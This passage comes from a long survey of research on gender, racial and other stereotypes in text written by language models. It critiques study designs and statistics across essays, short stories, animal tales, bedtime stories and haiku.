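Even so, 50 pairs are too few to check each task separately. If GPT-4o rates fiction as more stereotyped than people do, part of the difference between stories and other tasks comes from the rater. The researchers also chose pairs that cover the whole range of ratings, whereas most pairs in real chats score near zero, and it is easier to agree on clear cases than on subtle ones.

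#### Before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. Most research on post-training lacks this kind of comparison. Harmful gender stereotypes were less common after reinforcement learning on 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Lines fitted to the rates after training against the rates before had slopes from 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, so the final rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

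These slopes suggest that reinforcement learning reduced the differences between tasks instead of creating them. At GPT-4o's slope of 0.26, tasks with rates of 4% and 1% would end up at about 1% and 0.3%. The gap would shrink from 3 points to less than 1, though the first task would still have four times the rate of the second. This counts against the theory that post-training makes advice fair and leaves fiction unchanged, at least for this stage and this measure. It can't rule out the theory, because an earlier stage of post-training had already taught the models to follow instructions.

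### One proposition in three forms

Real requests differ in content as well as task. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, tried to hold the content fixed by putting the same 29 propositions about gender, region and occupation into three forms, all in Chinese:

- Form A asks how widely society holds a view.
- Form B asks for a recommendation in a high-stakes decision, such as whether to hire someone.
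- Form C asks how strongly a group goes with a trait.

All three use a scale from 1 to 5. The main analysis covers four Chinese models (Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) and GPT-5.5.

Zhou fitted a regression in which the effect of identity could differ between forms. Leaving out the terms that shift all the ratings in a form up or down, it looks like this:

rating = 0.801 × G − 0.854 × G × B − 0.517 × G × C

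G is 1 for the group that the stereotype concerns and 0 for the comparison. B and C are 1 for ratings from those forms and 0 otherwise. For form A, both are 0, so the effect of identity is simply +0.801. For the other forms, it is the sum of two numbers:

| Form | Calculation | Effect of identity |
|---|---|---|
| A: what society thinks | 0.801 | +0.801 |
| B: a high-stakes decision | 0.801 − 0.854 | −0.053 |
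| C: an association | 0.801 − 0.517 | +0.284 |

The two negative numbers in the regression are interactions, which are differences of differences like the genre effect, but between ratings instead of probabilities. Both are several times their standard errors (about 0.1), so they are unlikely to be due to chance. On the face of it, the models were strongly biased when they described society, slightly biased when they rated associations and not biased when they made decisions.

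Zhou warns against reading the results this way, because the forms may not measure the same thing. A high rating in form A may accurately reflect that many people are prejudiced, without showing whether the model shares the prejudice. If the forms measured one underlying bias, propositions with high ratings in one form should tend to have high ratings in another. But none of the 13 correlations Zhou could estimate exceeded 0.28 in absolute value. Before the experiment, Zhou had set a threshold for these correlations and committed to treating the results as purely descriptive if the correlations fell below it.

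Some of the content also changed between forms A and B, because B asks for a hiring decision, which needs a job, a candidate and some qualifications. Two raters agreed that the meaning had survived in only 15 of 58 comparisons between A and B. They disagreed about 41, mainly because one of them accepted almost every comparison. Four more raters, who had practised on examples first, rejected 38 of the 58 by majority vote. Forms A and C differ only in the question, and the first two raters agreed that every proposition meant the same in both. The drop of 0.517 between A and C is therefore better evidence of an effect of the task than the larger drop between A and B.

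#### Irony

Zhou also rewrote propositions in *yinyang*, a style of sarcasm on Chinese social media in which the writer pretends to agree with the view being mocked. This comparison is useful because genres differ partly in style. With 30 ironic propositions, changing the wording from formal to ironic raised the ratings by 0.577 more in form B than in form A, and by 1.121 more in form C than in form A.

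Those figures cover only ratings of the target group, so they don't show that irony widened the gap between groups. In a separate set of 40 association ratings, the gap was clearly above zero for three of the five models in formal language and mostly near zero in ironic language. But when the models continued a text freely, irony raised the bias score for four of the five. That result is hard to interpret because sarcasm is difficult to score. People who labelled a sample of statements for toxicity and discrimination agreed much less about the ironic versions than about the formal ones.

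### From surveys to stories

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, changed the task more, from a survey to creative writing. In the survey, they asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2) how warm and how competent society considers seven groups, including women, gay men, bisexual people and nonbinary people. Psychologists often use these two qualities to describe stereotypes.

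The survey answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 closely resembled the human ones. The models rated women as the warmest group and men as the most competent, and they rated nonbinary people relatively low. But their ratings were more positive overall, with averages between 3 and 4 out of 5 for every group, while people's averages ranged from 2 to 4.

The researchers then had the models write stories and character descriptions, 50 texts for each group, and counted words related to warmth and competence. These counts matched the human survey less well, although the order of the groups for competence was similar. The clearest stereotype was suffering, which neither scale measures. Texts about nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians often dwelt on it. Villagers condemn one bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". The words most typical of GPT-3.5's texts about heterosexual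 people included "family", "kindness" and "laughter".

The survey gave the models little chance to express negative stereotypes, so the results don't show that the models hid their stereotypes there and revealed them in fiction. Ostrow and Lopez offered the models only positive words, such as "sincere" and "capable", because they often refused to apply negative ones. The survey also asked for society's opinion, while the writing prompts didn't mention society. Three of the five writing prompts asked the model to imagine and describe someone, with no mention of a story. Ostrow and Lopez analysed all five together, so their figures can't separate stories from descriptions.

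### Essays that argue for one group

In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025) argue that long texts contain biases that short tests miss. They had five models write essays on questions such as why men are better leaders than women, then swapped the groups and asked again. Their 56 question templates and ten kinds of identity, including religion, age and body type, produced 11,948 prompts.

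A language model scored each essay on a scale from −1 to 2, where −1 meant the essay argued for the opposite group, 0 meant it was neutral, and 2 meant it strongly favoured the group the question called superior. The scorer agreed with human annotators on 90.6% of essays, close to the 91.7% agreement between annotators. Favouritism is the score for one order of the groups minus the score for the other. GPT-4o's essays scored 1.04 when the question asserted that Black people are superior to white people and 0.28 when it asserted the reverse, a difference of 0.76. All five models also favoured women over men.

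The essays show that a model can respond very differently to the same question when the groups change places. They don't show that length is responsible, because the researchers never asked for one-sentence answers to the same questions, and those might have been just as lopsided. The only result that connects the essays to a short test suggests that the two measure some of the same bias. Training Llama 3 on 2,000 examples that reject stereotypes about women and men reduced the gender gap in its essays by 34.6%, and its accuracy on BBQ rose from 52.9% to 54.3%.

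In *StereoTales*, an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations in stories. In the essays, "please do not rely on stereotypes" made extreme scores less common in four of the five models, but it slightly increased the average inequality between groups in all five. Both can happen if the instruction lowers scores more for one group than for another. Suppose the score for essays calling women superior falls from 1.5 to 1.2, while the score for those calling men superior falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Both scores are lower, but the gap between them has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. So an instruction that helps in one task, by one measure, could look harmful in another task, by a different measure.

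### Thirteen formats of the same length

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to changing only the genre. In 2023, for *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, they had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They used 13 formats, including biographies, social media profiles, self-introductions and horror stories, and collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in total.

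They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A higher value means that the model writes much the same thing about different members of the group. Texts about African Americans were more alike than those about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian Americans by 0.31 and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. The difference between women and men was only 0.04.

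The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. Lee and colleagues treated nearly 13 million pairs of texts as separate observations, even though each text belongs to 499 pairs. Better evidence for the race differences is that they were similar with six other ways of measuring likeness. But the gender difference for white and Asian Americans changed direction depending on the measure.

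Shared topics explain part of the similarity. Hardship was the main topic in 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% of those about Asian Americans, 19% of those about Hispanic Americans and 4% of those about white Americans. When the researchers told the model not to mention hardship, the differences in similarity shrank for African and Asian Americans but grew for Hispanic Americans, from 0.18 to 0.30. The differences also persisted in stories about a chef cooking for a loved one.

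Unfortunately, the main analysis doesn't report whether the differences between groups depended on the format. The model behind it is, in effect:

similarity = baseline for the format + effect of the group + remaining variation

The model gives each format its own baseline, so self-introductions can all be more alike than stories, for example. These baselines varied a lot, and format accounted for about a third of the variation that group differences left unexplained. But the model estimates a single group effect for all 13 formats. Lee and colleagues chose it because they didn't expect that effect to vary, so the analysis assumes that genre doesn't change the group effect and can't test whether it does.

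GPT-3.5 refused only 50 times, but 33 of those refusals were for horror stories and 13 were for funny ones, which is weak evidence that format mattered.

### What changed along with the task

The word "task" covers quite different things in these experiments.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | Occupations and scores | Genre, length, answer format |
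| Sommerauer and colleagues | Identities and traits | Length, answer format |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Names and the method of rating | Genre, topic, length, stakes |
| Zhou | Propositions (less so in decisions) and rating scale | Question, stakes |
| Ostrow and Lopez | Groups and models | Genre, length, answer format, whose view the prompt requests |
| Jeung and colleagues | Genre and question | Only the groups |
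| Lee and colleagues | Groups, labels and approximate length | Genre |

The prompts can also differ in less obvious ways. In the experiment by Lum and colleagues, the persona prompt explicitly asks for the person's gender and the exercise prompt asks for many pronouns, while the bedtime story prompt does neither. A model trained to be careful when a prompt mentions gender might therefore write more balanced personas than stories for a reason that has little to do with genre. *Redirected, Not Removed* has a similar problem because its tasks differ mainly in how the model has to answer.

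Feng and colleagues' twelve-task suite, which produced the haiku result, and Lee and colleagues' 13 formats are the best attempts to vary genre alone. Only the suite also fixes the theme, so Lee and colleagues' horror stories and biographies could differ in subject as well as form. But Lee and colleagues collected ten times as many texts per group and format as Feng and colleagues aimed for per occupation and task. If their regression let the effect of group vary by format, it would give 13 separate estimates for each group and show whether GPT-3.5 portrayed members of a group as more alike in biographies than in horror stories.

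## Short fiction: who the characters are and what lives they get

Most of what researchers know about stereotypes in generated writing comes from short stories. A study of one genre can show how much associations change when other parts of the prompt change, though it can't measure the effect of genre itself. A difference between genres means little if changing the animal in the prompt or adding a second character would have changed the result just as much.

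### How StereoTales finds an association

*StereoTales* covers more models and languages than any other study of stories discussed here. Each prompt fixes one attribute, and a model writes a story of about 200 words around it. Three other language models then read the story and record the main character's profile on 19 attributes, including age, religion, education, housing and political orientation. Le Jeune and colleagues checked some of the English and French profiles by hand and found few invented details, but profiles in the other eight languages could contain more.

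The statistical analysis has two steps. The first tests whether one attribute depends on another, for example whether characters' jobs depend on their gender. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table of counts at least as uneven as the observed one if the two attributes were unrelated. Cramér's V measures the strength of the connection, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). The researchers keep only pairs of attributes with at least a medium V.

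The second step looks for the particular values behind the connection, such as "woman" and "administrative job". Another Fisher test must show that the combination is more common than chance would explain, and its lift must be at least 2. Both steps correct for the number of tests.

Lift is easy to calculate by hand. Each model wrote 36 stories per attribute value in each language, or 360 over all ten languages. Suppose one model's stories came out like this (the job counts are invented):

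| Main character | Stories | In administrative jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 360 | 90 (25%) |
| Man | 360 | 20 (5.6%) |
| Non-binary person | 360 | 25 (6.9%) |
| All | 1,080 | 135 (12.5%) |

lift = P(administrative job | woman) ÷ P(administrative job) = 25% ÷ 12.5% = 2

This association barely passes the cut-off, although the women are four times as likely as the other characters to have an administrative job (25% against 6.25%). Lift compares the women's rate with the average for all characters, and the women raise that average because they are a third of the sample. If there were six groups of equal size, a rate 2.5 times that of the others would be enough to pass. The same cut-off is therefore stricter for gender than for age or region of origin.

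The test can be stricter still when the prompt gives the job and the model chooses the gender. Lift is then P(woman | administrative job) ÷ P(woman), which can't exceed 1 ÷ P(woman). About 60% of GPT-5.4's protagonists are women, according to Le Jeune and colleagues. If that also holds for its stories about jobs, making every administrative worker a woman would give a lift of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Six of the 23 models made administrative workers women often enough to pass. The other 17 may well have the same stereotype in a form this method can't detect.

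### What people rated as harmful

With all ten languages pooled, the method found 784 associations, and people rated 118 of them harmful. All 23 models produced six of the 118:

- people with little education work in trades and manual labour
- people in trades and manual labour have little education
- people with low incomes have little education
- non-binary people work in the arts
- people in poor health have a disability
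- conservatives are retired

About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, while around 30 appeared in only one. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the shared ones come from similar pretraining data and post-training methods. Larger and more capable models did no better. Most of the harmful associations involve education, income, employment or type of job, so class is a more common theme than race or gender.

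The link between Jewish characters and finance consists of two associations. The project's website reports that 12 models made people in business, finance or law Jewish unusually often, and nine gave Jewish characters such jobs unusually often. The average lift was 8.8 for the first association and 2.4 for the second. The first lift would be 8.8 even if only 4.4% of characters in these jobs were Jewish, compared with 0.5% of all characters. Le Jeune and colleagues' summary doesn't give the shares, so it isn't clear how often a reader would meet a Jewish character in one of these jobs.

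Some entries don't match any familiar stereotype. For example, fourteen models gave heterosexual characters little education. Writers seldom state that someone is heterosexual, so a prompt that specifies it may lead the model to write an unusual kind of story. This is only a guess, but if it is right, it is a reason to distrust associations with any identity that people normally leave unstated.

The raters also disagreed about some of the associations classed as harmful. An association counts as harmful if its median rating is at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about eight people rated each one. The link between low income and insecure work qualifies with an average rating of only 3.0. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would give that average and a median of 4, even though three people saw no harm. Other associations had much more support, such as the link between low income and illiteracy,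 with an average of 4.6.

### Different stereotypes in different languages

The same models produced different stereotypes in different languages. In English, they tended to give Latin American immigrants little education. The models made rural characters illiterate almost only in languages they associate with developing countries. About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages.

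That figure probably exaggerates the differences, because the tests for a single language use only 36 stories per attribute value. Suppose each association is equally strong in all ten languages, but the test has only a 20% chance of detecting it in each. Then 64% of the associations detected at least once would appear in only one or two languages, and would wrongly seem specific to them.

Missed detections can't easily explain the regional patterns, though. French, Italian and Dutch had unusually similar sets of harmful associations, and the similarity held when the researchers resampled the data. Dutch isn't closely related to the other two languages, so a shared region is a better explanation than shared grammar. Spanish and Portuguese also resembled each other, but less closely, perhaps because the models set stories in both languages mostly in Latin America.

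Before comparing the languages, Le Jeune and colleagues also listed the majority identities and protected minorities for each one, and predicted fewer harmful associations about the majorities and more about the minorities. Most of the significant results matched this prediction. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the seven languages where they are the majority. The researchers suspect that the word "Christian" in an English prompt evokes a working-class Latin American immigrant and the stereotypes about that group. If so, the apparent stereotype about religion is actually about class and migration, and a method that compares only two attributes at a time can't tell the difference.

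### Models judging their own stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models the same questions they had asked people. The models' average harm ratings correlated with people's at 0.62, and every model rated some of its own associations as harmful.

A model could be sincere in condemning a stereotype and still produce it in fiction, because the two tasks present it differently. Raters see the pattern stated in a single sentence. A model writing one story about a rich Jewish banker has no access to the thousands of other stories in the sample, and that story need not be harmful on its own. Similarly, a novelist might not notice that all the villains in ten novels have the same accent. Training a model to recognise harmful statements would therefore do little to fix the distribution of its characters.

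The models rated associations involving age, income, education and religion as slightly less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as slightly more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues call the lower ratings a blind spot. None of the differences exceeds about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

The simple agreement rates are less informative than they seem. On the project's website, individual models agree with people about whether an association is harmful 61% to 85% of the time. But people rated only about 15% of the associations harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would agree with them about 85% of the time.

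### Flattering stereotypes in older models

By 2023, models writing fiction had come to express stereotypes mostly in polite words. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They compared the descriptions of black and white people with ones that human writers had produced from the same prompt. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the human writers did, but only words that seem positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". None of the models' descriptions used "violent" or "lazy", which are also on the list for black people.

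The lists were a poor measure. GPT-3.5 used more of the words for black stereotypes in its white descriptions than in its black ones, because it described white men as tall and athletic too. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of a group than in descriptions of white people or men. They found "petite" for Asian women, "vibrant" for Latina women, and "resilience" for black women, among others. None of these words is an insult, but a reader who met only resilient black women would get a narrow idea of black women.

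The researchers also collected 30 stories for each of the 15 combinations. Apart from the group labels, the only distinctive words for white people and men were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and women of colour tended to be "determined" and to have "worked hard". So the theme of overcoming hardship appeared in the stories as well as the descriptions. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether it was stronger in one than the other, and 30 stories per group would have been too few for a precise answer.

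Those prompts all named an identity, so they couldn't show which groups models leave out when no identity is specified. *Laissez-Faire Harms*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, left identity open in its prompts and collected 500,000 outputs from models that are now old. The texts often omitted minority groups or gave them subordinate roles.

Newer models still associate some minorities with creative work. *When LLMs Imagine People* used lists of user profiles instead of stories, and nearly all of the 12 models it tested gave gay, lesbian and bisexual people a disproportionate share of creative and design jobs. The GPT-5 models also gave IT jobs to about 22% of gay and 26% of bisexual people, compared with 17% of heterosexual people. Earlier GPT models gave IT jobs to only about 10% of gay people.

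### Talking animals

In a story about an animal, a model can call the main character "it", an option it rarely has with people. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in up to three sentences. In the prompt, an animal says that it must go somewhere, and the text stops at "Upon arriving". The researchers used seven animals and four destinations, varied the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. A program then identified the pronouns referring to the animal.

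The models made 2.2% of the animals feminine and 40.6% masculine. The other 57.2% were neutral because the model used "it" or kept repeating a phrase such as "the bear". GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals masculine and OLMo 3 only 12%, but every model made fewer than 4% feminine. The nine feminine animals in Mistral Medium's 4,200 stories were all cats.

For comparison, 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had completed nearly the same story. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal. However, people saw only the version in which the animal goes to a river, while the 2.2% covers all four destinations. The fairest comparison uses the river stories alone:

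| Writer and destination | Masculine | Neutral | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all destinations | 40.6% | 57.2% | 2.2% |
| Models, river | 31.6% | 65.6% | 2.8% |
| People, river | 39.8% | 46.7% | 13.4% |

On the same prompt, the models wrote feminine animals 79% less often than people did, and masculine ones 21% less often. Since both were less common, the models did not simply replace "she" with "he". But the drop was much larger for feminine animals, so 92% of the animals the models gave a gender were masculine, compared with 75% for people.

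Published books are skewed as well. For an earlier article, Walsh examined 300 popular children's books, and the University of Washington (2026) summarises the results. Most of the 13 commonest animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. *The Pudding*'s readers, by contrast, made every animal masculine more often than feminine, including cats and birds. Neither group is an ideal standard. The readers volunteered for an online survey, and the books include older classics. (Whether human fiction is the right baseline at all is a question for a later section.)

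#### Is neutrality a safeguard?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender when it is ambiguous. Some of the results don't fit this very well, because the models kept 96% of birds neutral but made two-thirds of dogs masculine. A general rule against guessing gender should apply to both. People also wrote about birds neutrally more often than about any other animal, so calling a bird "it" may just be normal English.

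Cats are harder to explain that way. On the river prompt, the models kept 89% of cats gender-neutral, compared with 53% for people, but they gave dogs a gender more often than people did. The extra neutrality was greatest for cats and birds, two of the animals that tend to be female in children's books. This would be expected if something in the models' training discouraged "she" more than "he", but it doesn't show what that was. The researchers could test their explanation by giving the same prompts to a version of OLMo from before post-training.

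The paper's practical argument doesn't depend on the cause. A test that counted only stereotyped female characters would give these models an excellent score, because they wrote hardly any female characters. Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to vary their characters' genders. That seems right for a parent who wants many stories, but it doesn't determine which pronoun a character should have in any one story, and "it" may be a perfectly good choice.

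### A trait or an ending

The animal stories changed little with the destination or the temperature. Other details of a story have larger effects.

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 children's stories from five models. Some prompts asked only for a simple story. Others also required one, two or six attributes from a list of 28, which consists of 25 traits, such as caring or manipulative, and three kinds of ending. Psychological research links 12 of the traits with women and 12 with men. The researchers counted the gendered words in each story, including names, and calculated

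gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

With no attribute, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, meaning about 72% of the gendered words in a typical story were male. Three of the other four models were similar, and the smallest was close to balanced. With one attribute, GPT-4o's gap fell to 0.28, or about 64% male words.

Traits stereotypically associated with women lowered GPT-4o's gap by 0.21, and those associated with men raised it by 0.10. Two traits associated with the same gender had a stronger effect than one, while one of each roughly cancelled out. Positive traits favoured female characters in most models, even when the traits were stereotypically male.

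But stereotypes can't explain the whole reduction in the gap. If male and female traits were equally common, their effects would average out to a reduction of about 0.05, but the actual reduction was 0.15. Unless the averages cover different stories, the remaining attributes, which are the three endings and one trait without a gender stereotype, must have reduced the gap by more than 0.15 on average. Yet a bad ending isn't obviously feminine. One possibility is that the model defaults to a stock boy hero when told to "write a simple story", much as some models default to Elias and his lighthouse, and that any extra requirement leads it to write a different character. In that case, the strong male bias is a feature of the prompt with no added requirements more than of children's stories in general.

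### A second character and a darker mood

A character's traits can also depend on who else is in the story. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked small open models for realistic stories of up to ten sentences, set in 87 locations, such as a school. Some stories had one main character, and others had two from different groups. Another model listed each character's main features, and the researchers counted the features that were significantly more common for some groups than others.

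| Llama 3.2 3B's stories | Associations for women | Associations for men |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 169 | 113 |
| Two characters | 277 | 167 |
| Two characters, good and bad events | 423 | 251 |
| Two characters, negative events | 524 | 329 |

The sets of one-character and two-character stories contain the same total number of characters, so sample size doesn't explain the increase in associations. The associations also changed in content. Women on their own were often "determined", while women paired with a man were more often nervous or anxious. Perhaps a model writing about two people uses stereotypes as an easy way to make them differ. For religion, however, a second character slightly reduced the number of associations, so this can't be a general rule.

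Pan and colleagues added the darker versions because the ordinary stories with two characters were consistently cheerful. When prompted for difficulties and conflict, the model wrote Asian characters who struggled to communicate and black characters who faced racial scrutiny. A negative prompt will produce negative events, and some of these stories may be realistic. They are useful because they show which misfortunes the model gives to which people, a pattern that cheerful stories hide. The ratio between the sexes barely changed across the four versions, with women having between 1.5 and 1.7 times as many associations as men.

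The counts of associations need caution because the same feature could count as an association for three of the four racial groups. A feature qualified for a group if it was more common there than in the group with the lowest count, and if its distribution passed a significance test at the 5% level. The list of the strongest associations, for example, includes anxiety in legal settings for both white and Asian characters.

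### The child who hears the story

Bedtime stories can differ depending on the listener. *Once Upon a Bias* compares stories for daughters with stories for sons, using 62,873 stories by 16 models. The stories cover 35 family backgrounds and 12 storytellers, from mothers to family doctors. The researchers counted words from published dictionaries of agency (ambition and action) and communion (warmth and relationships).

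| Words per 1,000 | For daughters | For sons | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112% |

In a 150-word story, the difference in agency is about 0.4 words and the difference in communion is half a word. These differences are too small for a parent to notice in one evening, but they were very consistent. The pooled results went in the same direction for all 35 backgrounds and all 12 storytellers, and the balance shifted from communion toward agency for sons in all 15 models with enough valid stories. The change in career words looks the largest, but these words appeared only 320 times in the entire collection.

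The storyteller had little effect on agency and communion. The difference in sociability was larger with male storytellers, and largest when the storyteller was the child's father.

It is less certain that readers notice what the dictionaries measure. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgements of agency hardly matched the agency counts (0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero). The evidence that daughters hear warmer stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons hear about more active heroes. The counts also cover every character in a story. If the models tend to write about girls for girls and boys for boys, the difference could come from how they portray girls and boys as heroes rather than from how they treat the listener.

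### The personality of the writer

A change in the writer's personality can matter as much as a change in gender, according to *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Tanay Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). Six models wrote 23,400 texts as Indian professionals with various personalities. The texts are lesson plans, reports, letters and similar documents, though the paper calls them stories, so the results apply more to workplace writing than to fiction.

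The researchers scored each sentence by whether its embedding was closer to male stereotypes, such as "assertive", or female ones, such as "nurturing". They scored each text by its most extreme sentence. Manipulative and psychopathic personalities moved the scores toward the male side, while emotional and open-minded ones moved them toward the female side. Hindi texts started further toward the male side than English texts in five of the six models, but personality affected them less.

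In the detailed results, agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness also moved texts toward the male side, by about as much as these "dark" traits did, although the abstract contrasts the dark traits with socially desirable ones. The result for agreeableness is odd, since "cooperative" and "empathetic" are on the female list. Kumar and colleagues checked their method with human annotators, who found the text with a personality more stereotyped than the one without in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. But the annotators did not judge whether the stereotypes were male or female, so the check did not test the surprising part of the results, which is the direction of the shift.

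### Do models prefer male or female characters?

The studies of gender in stories appear to contradict one another. Chen and colleagues found far more women than men in stories about people with jobs, whereas the animal stories contained almost no female characters. Differences in prompts and counting methods explain at least some of the disagreement.

| Study | What the prompt provides | What the researchers count | Result |
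|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A person with an occupation | Gender of the main character | Usually 65% to just over 80% women |
| Finkley and colleagues | A talking animal | Pronouns for the animal | 41% masculine, 2% feminine |
| Masoudian and colleagues | A request for a simple story | All gendered words | 69% to 73% male in four of five models |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | One attribute and a situation | Gender of the main character | About 60% women for GPT-5.4, about 60% men for GPT-5 Mini |

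Occupations are probably the most important difference. Researchers have spent years testing models for stereotypes about doctors and nurses, so developers have had good reason to train against them. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked animals. The training text may matter too, because research they cite found that female human characters became steadily more common in children's books during the twentieth century, but female animals did not.

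The counting method can also reverse a result. In a story where a girl rescues her father and two brothers from a dragon, 10 of the gendered words might refer to the girl and 15 to the men and boys. The story would then have a female protagonist but a gap of +0.2 toward male words. Chen and colleagues would count it as a story about a girl, while Masoudian and colleagues would count it as leaning male, and both counts would be accurate.

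Models differ even when they come from the same company. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini produced opposite gender majorities on identical prompts, so the choice of prompt or measure cannot explain the difference. A claim that language models favour men or women therefore needs to specify the model as well as the kind of story.

Finkley and colleagues didn't ask for stories about people, so their results can't show how much of the male bias is specific to animals. A direct test would be to ask the same model for stories about a bear, a bear who works as a nurse, a person, and a person who works as a nurse, and to record the main character's gender the same way each time. If the model usually called the nurse bear "she" and the plain bear "he", occupation would matter more than species.

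## Poems, songs and jokes, written and judged by models

A short story usually gives its main character a job, a home and a family, so researchers can count how often each group gets each kind of life. A haiku may contain no people, which is probably one reason for the lack of research on stereotypes in very short forms. The twelve-task experiment included haiku, short poems and songs, but no other controlled study seems to have asked models for the same poem or lyrics under different identities. There is more evidence about jokes, and much more about how models judge writing.

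### What the haiku form requires

The Haiku Society of America's *Definitions of Haiku & Related Terms* (2004) describes a haiku as a short poem that uses images to convey an experience of nature or the season and links it to human life. A traditional Japanese haiku has 17 sounds in a pattern of five, seven and five. It also has a word that indicates the season and a "cutting word" that marks a pause. The most common technique is to put two images side by side, as in this invented example:

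*frost on the window / my father's coat still hanging / by the kitchen door*

"Frost" indicates winter, the first line break serves as a cutting word, and readers have to connect the cold with the coat themselves.

An exact syllable count matters less in haiku than many people think. The sounds that Japanese poets count are short, and 17 of them last about as long as 12 English syllables. *A note from Jim Kacian about contemporary haiku* (Kacian, 2024) gives 8 to 12 syllables as the traditional length among experienced poets in English. By that standard, the invented example and the 17-syllable haiku about stars from the twelve-task experiment are too long. Haiku poets also tend to avoid metaphors, so a strict judge could have rejected the "Asian" poem for its whispering stars.

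Haiku began in Japan as the opening verse of a longer linked poem. Poets were writing them in French by 1905, and Ezra Pound, Amy Lowell and Jack Kerouac later wrote them in English. In 1973 the Haiku Society of America still defined a haiku first as a Japanese poem and second as "a foreign adaptation" of one, but its 2004 definition doesn't mention nationality.

None of these conventions concerns the poet's ethnicity. Even the season word can be local, so a poet in Minnesota could write about ice fishing. A model that puts lanterns and silk into a haiku adds a setting that the form doesn't require. Cherry blossom is harder to classify, because it suggests Japan but is also a traditional season word for spring.

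### AI haiku and Japanese readers

In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (September 2026), six models each wrote 12 haiku in Japanese. The researchers discarded any that broke the five-seven-five pattern or lacked a season word, and mixed the rest with 12 prize-winning haiku by people. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities read six poems by one model and six by people, rated them, and guessed who had written each. The researchers also had the model Grok guess.

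| Model that wrote the AI haiku | Students' correct guesses | Grok's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| StableLM-7B | 52% | 50% |
| LLM-JP | 59% | 71% |
| Gemma-2B | 61% | 83% |
| LLaMA-2 | 67% | 79% |

Each figure for the students is based on 288 guesses, so its margin of error is about 6 points. The students therefore did no better than chance with the first three models. Grok scored exactly 50% on those three because it attributed every poem to a human.

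The students' guesses depended heavily on taste, as they tended to attribute the poems they liked to people, whoever had written them. Their guesses also depended on the other poems in the set. They correctly identified 52% of the human haiku when the rest were by GPT-5, but 69% of the same haiku when the rest were by LLaMA-2. Similarly, a judge model that compares several poems could rate one differently depending on the quality of the others.

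The study leaves almost every question about identity open. The researchers didn't compare haiku written for poets of different ethnicities or count Japanese settings. They also told readers nothing about the poets' backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether readers would like a haiku more after learning that its author was Japanese.

The researchers came closest to testing the effect of identity while preparing their prompts. They got better results when they told a model that it was a "Japanese-language" haiku poet than when they called it a "Japanese" one. The change lowered perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, from about 52 to 34 for StableLM-7B and from about 6,975 to 530 for Gemma-2B. Low perplexity isn't the same as quality, since clichés are very predictable, but the researchers also found the imagery more coherent. They suggest that the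 "Japanese-language" wording resembles common instructions to do something in Japanese. If so, the difference came from the phrasing and not from anything the models associate with Japanese people.

### Song lyrics and dialect

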